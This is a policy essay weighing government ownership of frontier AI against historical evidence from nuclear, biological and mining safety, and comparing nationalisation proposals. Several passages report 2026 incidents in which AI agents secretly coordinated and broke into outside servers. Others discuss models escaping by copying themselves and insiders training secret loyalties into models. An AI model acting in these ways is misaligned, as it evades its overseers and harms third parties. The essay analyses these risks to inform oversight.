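A law could fill its whole row in that table and still have little effect. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53. That is 0.02% of $5 billion, the three-year revenue at which a company enters the FRONTIER bill's largest category. If a delay cost such a company $10 million a day, waiting three hours would cost more than the fine. Damage to its reputation might deter it more, but only if the violation were discovered. The AI Kill Switch Act's proposed penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order would be a stronger deterrent.

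Reporting duties also depend on what companies classify as an incident. According to California's complaint, OpenAI did not announce most of its losses of control. A broader legal definition would help, but an engineer would still have to recognise that a strange log entry came from a loss of control rather than a software fault. The regulator would then need staff who can judge whether the company's explanation makes sense.

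Auditors may also have divided loyalties. Under the July FRONTIER text, neither a developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer still chooses the auditor and may pay for the work. An auditor who stops a profitable training run may not get next year's contract. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, the Super Intelligence Force's vice chair, has said that government officials could verify the auditors' findings. Nobody can judge that arrangement until an auditor has given a large company an unwelcome finding.

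Legal texts can also understate a government's power. The June order made model reviews voluntary, but in the same month the Commerce Department used an export law to cut off foreign users' access to two of Anthropic's leading models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone else within hours. Developers now know that they might face similar action if they decline a voluntary review. The department could presumably use the same threat to make a company investigate signs of misalignment, but its only known intervention was prompted by concern about a jailbreak.

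## Historical evidence on state-run dangerous technologies

In June 2026, the American government cut off foreigners' access to two AI models because it worried the models might be misused. It took control of nuclear technology in the 1940s for much the same reason. The histories of nuclear and biological weapons offer some evidence on whether a state that keeps a technology from its enemies also runs it safely, but there are too few cases to show how often accidents happen. Economists have more systematic evidence from power stations, waterworks and coal mines, where accidents are more common and less severe.

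### The American nuclear weapons programme

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and told most workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs. In 1947, a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over. The law gave it ownership of the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it, and treated ideas about weapon design as secret from the moment somebody had them. Companies and universities operated most of the sites under contract.

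Even this did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British security had cleared, worked at Los Alamos and gave Soviet intelligence the design in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested four years later, was close to a copy of it.

Secrecy also made accidents more likely. The Army had not told workers at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, what they were making. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a visiting colleague found them storing large quantities of uranium in solution, unaware that water slows neutrons and so allows a much smaller amount of uranium to start a chain reaction. Los Alamos said it could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew how it worked. The Army gave in, and engineers redesigned the storage. The secrecy was a conflicting safeguard, since it hindered spies but could have killed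 workers.

Even scientists who understood the danger sometimes took foolish risks. In August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night at Los Alamos when he dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core and set off a burst of radiation that killed him. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a shell around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand only after this second accident. Both men had passed the Army's security checks, which did not assess how they handled plutonium.

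Contamination harmed many more people. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had badly underestimated its yield, and its fallout reached Rongelap Atoll and a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. The Navy took about two days to evacuate the islanders, and one of the fishermen died that September. At Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, staff deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in December 1949 to practise detecting Soviet plants by their emissions. That was hundreds of times as much as escaped in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. People living downwind of Hanford learned of the release only in 1986. Hanford also left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked.

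Some of the secrecy had little to do with keeping information from enemies. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents about experiments on people if those documents might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

The programme did much better at preventing the worst danger, an accidental nuclear explosion. No American nuclear weapon has ever produced one, although the Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving such weapons between 1950 and 1980. In 1961, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming sequence before a simple switch stopped it. This record was partly due to designers' hard work to prevent accidental explosions, but it is hard to say how much was luck.

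The AEC also both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no authority over the weapons plants. The Department of Energy, which later took over the plants, argued that federal hazardous-waste law did not apply to them, until a court rejected the argument in 1984. Congress created a safety board for the weapons sites in 1988, but it can only make recommendations. In 1989, FBI agents raided the department's Rocky Flats plant near Denver, and the contractor that ran it eventually pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

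### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had an additional reason to hide its biological weapons, because it had joined a treaty that banned them. In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them south over homes and a ceramics factory. People fell ill over the next six weeks. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues, who investigated in the city in the early 1990s, counted at least 66 deaths. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, heard a figure of 105.

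Most of the victims Meselson's team traced lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, directly downwind of the compound. Animals died as far as 50 kilometres away. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped.

According to Alibek, a technician removed a clogged filter from the exhaust of a drying machine and left a note, but nobody recorded the removal in the logbook, and the next shift started the machine without a filter. Alibek was not there, and he dates the mistake several days earlier than the weather records suggest. If his account is roughly right, a laboratory that guarded its spores very carefully against outsiders released them because of a record-keeping mistake.

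Officials blamed meat from infected animals. Health workers vaccinated tens of thousands of people and handed out antibiotics, but doctors had to treat patients who had inhaled anthrax while the government insisted that they had eaten it. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples that later helped to show that the disease had entered through the lungs. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, admitted thirteen years later, in May 1992, that the military had caused it.

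The two programmes show that a state can guard a technology closely and still be careless with it. They also suggest that secrecy makes theft harder but makes it easier to hide mistakes from people who could learn from them. They don't show that private owners would have been more careful, since nobody has run a private programme of the same kind.

### Nuclear power stations under new owners

Economists have been better able to compare owners in civilian nuclear power. Starting in the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners depended on market prices. Some politicians feared that the new owners would cut corners.

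Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at reactors that were not. This method removes the effects of nationwide trends and lasting differences between plants. She looked at fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, workers' radiation exposure, and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Safety was no worse after the sales and may have improved, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

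Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the sales and the mergers that followed came with a 10% increase in operating efficiency, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down. In an early draft, they also estimated that emergency shutdowns became less frequent. This estimate was not statistically significant at the conventional level (p = 0.09), but it was precise enough to make an increase of more than 5% in emergency shutdowns unlikely.

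The safety improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this line of research, and the apparent effect of the sales on unplanned emergency shutdowns became much smaller. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safest conclusion is that the sales did no measurable harm.

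This is also weaker evidence against state ownership than it looks. Benson (2019) points out in *Unbundling the Atom* that a "public utility" is one that provides a public service, and that many belong to private shareholders. Most of the reactors in these sales went from one kind of private company to another, so the studies mainly test the effect of giving an owner more to gain from running a plant well.

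Hausman's explanation does not transfer easily to AI. A safety problem that shuts a reactor costs its owner about $120,000 for each lost hour at a typical plant, by Davis and Wolfram's estimate, so careful maintenance pays for itself. When OpenAI's staff discovered their agents' message board, stopping the test would have delayed the company's work, and continuing did the company no harm until the agents broke into someone else's servers. Hausman adds that the incentive works only because a strong regulator can close an unsafe plant. She also warns that the owner of a plant that is about to close anyway might neglect repairs, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophic accident.

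### When a government regulates itself

A government that owned its AI developers would presumably still write safety rules for them. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) explains why public bodies may be more likely to break such rules than private firms. A company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a city waterworks has to persuade politicians to raise the money. Punishment also has less effect on public bodies. A fine takes money from the public the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator can't threaten to shut down a body like the Navy. Public bodies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over a dam that threatened an endangered species, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

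Konisky and Teodoro tested this with American data on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals subject to the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities subject to the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. These are good comparisons because public and private facilities of each kind do nearly the same work under the same rules. Konisky and Teodoro also controlled for factors such as facility size, past violations, and local poverty and unemployment.

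| Type of violation | Average for all facilities | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the clean air rules | 11% of plants and hospitals in a year | About 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent breach of the clean air rules | 5% of plants and hospitals in a year | About 20% more likely |
| Unsafe water or inadequate treatment | 0.15 per utility in a year | About 14% more |
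| Failure to test water or report the results properly | 0.69 per utility in a year | About 29% more |

The largest relative difference is in testing and reporting, which managers control more directly than the quality of the water that reaches them. A similar weakness would matter a lot for AI, because a regulator would depend on developers to run tests and report the results.

The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public bodies is mixed. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the clean air rules were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones. But they were only about 1% less likely to be sanctioned at all, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Regulators also seemed slightly less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

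These results warrant caution. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, public facilities still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in an earlier study of drinking water that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro think the two studies' results broadly agree. Most of the public facilities in Konisky and Teodoro's data belonged to local governments, and only 15 federal power plants were included. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

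An AI laboratory run by national security officials might be harder to regulate than a town's water utility. Federal facilities must, with a few exceptions, follow the same clean air rules as everyone else, according to the EPA's *Clean Air Act (CAA) and Federal Facilities*. But California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill exempt the federal government's lawful activity, so a federal AI laboratory might not be subject to any comparable rule.

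### State and small mines in China

Chinese coal mining seems to support the opposite conclusion. More than 6,000 miners died in 2003 by the official count, according to a statement at a 2004 U.S. congressional hearing. The government had some control over safety in large state-owned mines but almost none over small private ones, where most fatal accidents occurred. Around the same time, a Chinese safety official said that small mines accounted for more than 70% of deaths, Mining Monthly reported.

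Small mines also produced a lot of coal. Township and village enterprises mined 46% of China's output in 1997, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China's Coal Mining Industry*. If small mines produced 46% of the coal and had 70% of the deaths, they had about 2.7 times as many deaths per tonne as larger mines. The two percentages come from different years and may not cover exactly the same mines, so the true ratio could be quite different.

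But this compares large mines with small ones as much as state mines with private ones. A large mine can afford better machinery and ventilation, and inspectors can find it more easily. The Jamestown Foundation adds that owners of small mines spent little on safety because the state might close their mines at any time, as it did with many in 1998 during a coal glut. Similarly, an AI company that expected a government takeover might stop investing in research that would pay off only afterwards.

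State ownership had not guaranteed safety either. *The Track and Logic of Regulatory State Building in China* describes an earlier period when the state ran the mines, the railways that carried the coal and the offices that sold it. Production took priority over safety. Mines kept digging even when the government told them to produce less, and one province accumulated 70 million tons of unsold coal.

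Deaths in China's coal mines fell from 7,000 in 2002 to 245 in 2022, according to Hou, a journalist at the Chinese news site Jiemian. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, thinks the improvement is almost certainly real, but *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (2022) found structural underreporting. Both could be right if deaths fell a great deal but by less than the government claims. China's party newspapers have given less coverage to accidents in state-owned mines than in private ones, so state ownership can affect how much the public hears about a danger.

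### Fewer operators or a better regulator

A government takeover of AI would probably change the owner, the number of developers and the regulator at once. There is only modest evidence about the effect of ownership alone. In the American environmental data, public facilities broke somewhat more rules than private ones under the same regulator. The reactor sales mostly moved plants between private owners, so they are weak evidence about government ownership.

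Merging the operators might help by spreading good practice. In the early 1990s, French reactors were more reliable than American ones, and the researchers Benson cites attributed this to standard designs and a national monopoly that could pass lessons from one plant to another. But in 2009–2018, American reactors were available 92% of the time and French ones 73%, although this measures reliability, not safety. After the sales in the United States, the three largest companies came to own more than a third of nuclear capacity, but in their draft, Davis and Wolfram attribute very little of the efficiency gain to this consolidation.

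The fall in Chinese mining deaths gives more support to having fewer operators. Hou reports that the government closed or changed the status of 90% of small independent pits, but many of these had been among the most dangerous mines in the country. Closing the most careless operators is a different policy from merging the leading ones, and in AI the frontier developers are already few and large.

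The evidence that regulators matter is somewhat better. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors had fewer reportable safety events if their operating licences had taken longer to review, even after controlling for many other differences. Perhaps reviewers used the extra time to find problems, or perhaps the builders did. An AI regulator that wanted the same benefit would need authority to delay a project until its questions were answered.

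Inspectors' skill also seems to matter, though perhaps not much. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the American nuclear regulator tends to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised staff scores in emergency training by only 0.3 percentage points, and nobody knows how much that would change the risk of a meltdown.

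Regulators can also get too close to those they regulate. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, studied reforms that moved control of Chinese coal mine safety between the central government and local officials. They argue that local officials are more likely to let mines use profitable but dangerous methods. An earlier version, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), compared provincial data from the decentralised years, 1998 to 2000, with data from the rest of 1995 to 2005, and found higher death rates under local control. Central control therefore helped here by putting some distance between the inspectors and the mines. A ministry that both owned and inspected an AI laboratory would have no such distance, even if it were part of the central government.

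### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of a bomb, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium before they could test one. Someone who steals the weights of an AI model has the finished product and needs only enough suitable processors to run it. Securing the technology is therefore more valuable for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, but one lapse can undo it completely. A misaligned model that copied itself to outside servers would be as hard to recall as stolen weights.

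AI also differs from early nuclear weapons in who funds the work and employs the experts. The American government paid for the Manhattan Project and became the only lawful customer for what it made. Today, private companies employ most of the people who know how to train a frontier model, and they own the data centres. A government that wanted an AI version of the Manhattan Project would have to begin by acquiring an existing industry, along with its methods and habits. It could also find it difficult to staff an independent regulator, because it would be recruiting experts from the same companies or from its own new laboratory.

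The accidents at Los Alamos and Sverdlovsk also stayed fairly local. Slotin's mistake killed one person, and the others in the room survived the initial exposure. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended when the last people who had inhaled the spores had recovered or died. A misaligned AGI, however, might spread without limit and resist attempts to stop it. An owner who is 20% more careful on average could still cause a catastrophe through one exceptional lapse. Studies of ordinary rule-breaking provide little evidence about such lapses.

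The nuclear industry and the mines also had many chances to learn from small accidents what was dangerous. Regulators could use those lessons to set limits on radiation, gas or contaminants, and an inspector could measure whether a site exceeded them. The message boards and break-ins of 2026 may provide some of the same lessons for AI, but inspectors still have no agreed way to measure whether a model has goals its developers did not intend. An independent AI regulator with full power to shut down a laboratory would have to act on much weaker evidence than a nuclear inspector has.

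## Nationalisation proposals and their tradeoffs

Proposals to nationalise AI differ in who would own the work, who would direct it and who could inspect it. Direction and inspection may matter more than ownership. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from Forethought, concludes that the difference between good and bad versions of a single project is much larger than the difference between having one project and having several.

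### Who would command, own and inspect

The most prominent design is an American project to beat China to AGI, similar to the one Leopold Aschenbrenner described in 2024. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a version called the US National Project. The government would merge the country's AI laboratories, or back one of them, and try to stop other countries from catching up. It would then rush to build systems far smarter than human experts, perhaps to gain a decisive military advantage. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favour an eventual international halt to frontier AI development. They describe the project because they think the US government is likely to attempt something like it and consider it very dangerous.

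The government might be able to start such a project without buying any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence, and control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a president could use these powers to claim so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. The laboratories would still belong to their shareholders but would in effect work for the government. She warns that people disagree about whether this would work, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

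A government can also own part of a company without controlling it. In 2025, the United States invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9% of its common stock and got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A "golden share" gives the government a veto over certain decisions, however little of the company it owns. The Trump administration has used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, according to the R Street Institute. Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some people want golden shares in AI companies, with a veto when public safety is at risk. That could help prevent misalignment if the veto covered training runs and somebody in government could interpret the test results.

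Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a multinational project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that a group of mostly Western governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and nobody else in a member country could train a model with more than 10^27 operations without permission. Every founding government would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres and hold part of the encrypted model weights.

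The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire and when to deploy a model, would require two thirds. The other founders would together have another 15%, for a total of 67%, so the United States would need nearly all of them or some support from other members. The draft treaty's list of major decisions doesn't mention starting a training run. Members would have to agree on a safety policy for development by the same two-thirds majority, but within that policy the United States could apparently decide by itself when to train the next model. Most of the unintended breaches of 2026 happened during training and testing.

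*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) offers an alternative to nationalisation. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy their shares. The host government would set safety rules and could stop development until a company met them, but it would promise not to seize the company. In one version, a single American company would get enough government help to take a large lead, and no foreign country could own more than perhaps 20% of it.

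Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in AGI and the other 95.8% of humanity had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. This comparison is more about money than control, though. Purely as an illustration, Bostrom suggests a class of shares with 1,000 votes each. If one share in a thousand belonged to that class and the rest had one vote each, the holders of the special shares would outvote all the others combined. He would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely, but founders and investors might not agree.

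| Design | Who would command | Who would own | Who would inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity stakes | Company managers, subject to any government veto | Mostly private shareholders | Existing regulators and auditors |
| US National Project | The US government | The government, or companies working for it | Unsettled |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's centralised project | Project leaders and the president, with a board that can refuse permission | Possibly the same companies as now | The board, internal auditors and a separate risk team |
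| Forethought's multinational project | Member governments, by weighted vote | Member countries and private investors | Member governments |
| Open global investment | Company boards, under the host country's law | Shareholders around the world | The host government |

### What a single project might gain

The usual argument for a merger is that it would end the race between domestic companies. Forethought agrees that a merger would reduce racing but doubts that it would do so by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and the government could regulate a race between companies without merging them. Companies also have reasons to compete on safety. They can look for faults in each other's products, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and sell safer systems to customers who can tell the difference. The last reason may be weak. Anthropic's own employees preferred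 the version of Mythos 5 that scored slightly worse on alignment tests, because it was easier to work with.

A merger might also improve security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing model weights. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best ones. But it would also be a more attractive target, and a large enough project might employ more people who could leak its secrets than the separate companies did. Forethought also sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves.

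Forethought expects centralisation to do more to keep AI from terrorists than from China, because China has the resources to overcome better defences and would try harder if it felt threatened. If so, the security argument for centralisation is strongest when the concern is misuse by weaker outside groups, which the imagined takeover was meant to prevent.

Better security could do more against misalignment if the government designed it to stop models from escaping as well as to stop thieves from getting in. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends disconnecting the data centres used for training from outside networks. OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face from an isolated data centre. But nobody could shut down such a data centre remotely, so even the president would have to send the order through a person on site. Full isolation might therefore be hard to combine with the multinational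 plan's kill switches, if leaders in nine capitals are supposed to use them.

The ability to pause may be the most valuable power that a single project would gain. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Stopping training would be expensive for a company that still owed about $414 billion. A government that took over the company would inherit those contracts unless it cancelled them by law, but it can survive a loss that would bankrupt a business. Barnett and Scher oppose the national project but agree that it might make a later halt easier, because fewer developers would have to cooperate.

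Forethought replies that slowing down might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, even if its lead were larger than the companies' would have been. Another Forethought note suggests agreeing in advance that when AI reaches certain capabilities, the United States will pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. This plan doesn't require nationalisation, but it depends on the president keeping that commitment when the time comes.

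### How a project could stop itself

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She draws on interviews with experts to propose seven safety features in case it does: reporting rules with protection for dissent, pause procedures, an oversight board, auditing and risk monitoring, a division to watch foreign projects, research on verifying treaties, and limits on using AI to do AI research.

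Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause procedures, even a low-level technician who suspected that a model was trying to break out of its training environment could have the run stopped immediately by calling a single senior colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so it could not talk him out of stopping the run. The technician might have to justify the pause within the hour, and extending it would require approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. She admits that a spy could use the same right to sabotage the project, but thinks the need for senior approval would limit the damage.

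The project would also have checkpoints, for example before training starts, before staff use the model internally, and before it gets access to new systems. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case to the board, and work would stop unless a supermajority accepted it. This is a stronger protection than the right to stop a run, which only helps if someone uses it. At OpenAI, the staff on call learned about the agents' message board and advised that the test could continue, so they might not have used such a right.

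She thinks long pauses are likely, because nobody may be able to make a convincing safety case for very advanced systems by the time the project could build them. A board would need real power to enforce these pauses. An act of Congress would let her proposed board refuse permission, whereas the safety board for American nuclear weapons sites can only make recommendations. Its members would be civilians chosen for their understanding of AI risks, which many AI experts lack.

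Congress could impose nearly all of this on private companies. The main advantage of a single project is that it could have one set of rules for when to stop, and its leaders would not have to worry about a less careful company overtaking them. They might still abandon those rules for fear that a less careful country would overtake them.

### What it might cost

The most serious drawback is the risk of insider misuse. Someone who wants to seize power today needs many other people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Bostrom notes that AGI could automate much of the work of intelligence, propaganda, policing and war, which could make a coup easier. Forethought thinks a single project would make a coup more likely because no other Western developer would have comparable systems, people outside the project would have less access to advanced AI, and its leaders would be closer to the government.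 A few insiders could also train a model to have secret loyalties, so that it appeared to serve the project while serving them. With fewer independent experts, these insiders would be less likely to get caught.

Competition protects less against secret loyalties than this suggests, since companies rarely let rivals examine unreleased models. Company leaders could also misuse an AGI, and unlike a president, they don't have to win elections. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a handful of powerful companies already train the frontier models. But her safeguards do little about the problem, which she says is beyond the scope of her paper. Her board would judge only technical safety, as far as possible. It could reject a model that disobeyed the president, but it would have no clear authority to stop him from using an obedient one against his opponents.

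Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the first stage of training and safety testing, and letting private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. This would concentrate less power while still ending the race to train ever larger models. However, Forethought worries that a government could easily reverse such rules. A monopoly shares its best products only while it is forced to, because it doesn't need to sell them to survive, as a company with competitors does.

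A single project would also lose outside critics. In 2026, METR's investigators published an account of OpenAI's agents, and California sued the company. A federal project could classify its test results, and a state would find it much harder to sue. Even senior officials might know little about the project. Bostrom recalls that Harry Truman, as vice president, did not learn of the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for dissent, with an independent panel and a representative who could keep employees anonymous. She adds that existing whistleblower law might not be enough, because it protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts can't agree on how likely a loss of control is.

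Centralisation could also intensify the race between countries, which in earlier models could cancel out the benefit of having fewer domestic companies. Forethought thinks China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Barnett and Scher include sabotage and nuclear threats among the possible responses. Merging American computing capacity might increase the US lead, but only if China doesn't speed up by as much and bureaucracy doesn't slow the American project down first.

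The multinational project and open global investment both try to make foreign governments less hostile by giving them something to lose. Forethought's draft treaty invites China to join and gives a share of the profits to countries that cooperate without joining. Bostrom would let rivals own part of the company. But foreign governments would have to trust the US government, which in June ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two of its models. Bostrom anticipates this problem and would put some data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the US government broke its promises.

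Governments might also struggle to find enough experts. Bostrom observes that no national government is publicly known to run a frontier AGI project. A government could bring in the companies' staff, but some of the best researchers might refuse to work for it, or for a particular president. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the federal government's ordinary auditors could judge an AGI project's safety methods, and recommends a specialised inspector. The inspector would have to come from the same small pool of experts as the board and the research teams.

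Finally, nationalisation would remove some useful private incentives. In his R Street Institute essay, Adam Thierer argues that officials would protect favoured firms and that innovation would stagnate. Slower progress could help prevent misalignment, but developers would also lose an incentive to make reliable products. Forethought published a multinational plan, but its author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against that hope, but they happened during training and testing, which customers see little of and so put little pressure on developers to improve.

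Forethought guesses that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it is very uncertain. It puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, and accepts that a higher risk of AI takeover might outweigh the risk of dictatorship. That would favour centralisation only if a single project made takeover much less likely, which Forethought doubts. The disagreement therefore depends more on whether a government project would use its freedom from competition to be careful than on how dangerous misalignment is.

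### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute gives some evidence of what the US government wants from AI when it has the power to insist. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, which lets it keep contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government did so because Anthropic insisted on certain limits on how its models could be used and spoke publicly about its concerns. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

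The government argued that Claude might be unreliable when lives depended on it. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government produced evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

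Anthropic denied that it was a supply chain risk. It argued that the law required proof of malice and that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment.

The courts have reached different conclusions under the two laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California blocked one designation as "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law doesn't require malice, but the dissenting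 judge thought it did. The court also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic has challenged the decision, which was still in force in mid-November.

The Pentagon and Anthropic could both describe the same refusal as a safety matter. The Pentagon could argue that a model that disobeys a lawful order is dangerous in roughly the way a misaligned one is, while Anthropic could argue that a limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons protects people from misuse by the state. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung described this conflict between obedience and resistance to misuse in theory.

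The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its own use of AI, while the Commerce Department, in the same administration, apparently issued its June order because it worried that Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were too weak. Neither action was about what a model with the wrong goals might do during training. A government project with these priorities would reduce misuse by outsiders but might leave the risk of misalignment about the same.

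Other governments might not behave like this. An army has good reason not to let a supplier veto its operations, and many people would rather have elected officials than company managers decide how to fight. Congress could also pass laws limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind a nationalised laboratory too. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling may let agencies exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions get in the government's way, and if the government owned the laboratories, no supplier would remain to object.

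### The argument over ownership in 2026

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies without paying their owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) clarified this for readers who took his first column for a call to bail the companies out, and said the government could use the Defense Production Act to take them. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, because a few untrustworthy men control a technology that its own researchers say could kill everyone.

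Ackerman is right that this is a strange amount of power for private citizens to have, but the powers Hastings-Woodhouse describes under the Act cover contracts and supplies, not ownership. The Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Confiscation would give their models to the government that runs that security state, so his proposal needs a plan for insider misuse at least as much as Aschenbrenner's does.

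Thierer opposes every version of government ownership, including equity stakes. Besides stagnation and favouritism, he fears that officials would use their influence to control what AI systems tell people. He cites threats by the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to revoke broadcasters' licences over coverage the chairman disliked. This worry about insider misuse is reasonable and applies to a president of either party. But his preferred remedies, such as broad taxes and generally applicable regulations, would help prevent misalignment only if the regulations covered training and internal use.

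Several proposals for part ownership fall between these positions. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies. The stakes President Trump has suggested would probably be smaller, since OpenAI had discussed offering the government 5%, according to CoinGape. R Street's essay mentions reports of preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, but a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. NetChoice, an industry group, calls equity stakes "a Trojan horse for partial nationalization".

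A small government stake might be worse for safety than either side assumes. OpenAI is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which 5% would be worth $70 billion. A government with that stake would lose money whenever it delayed one of the company's models. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Giving the shares to an independent fund with no say over regulation would reduce this conflict. The public could then share the profits, but the stake would not make AI safer.

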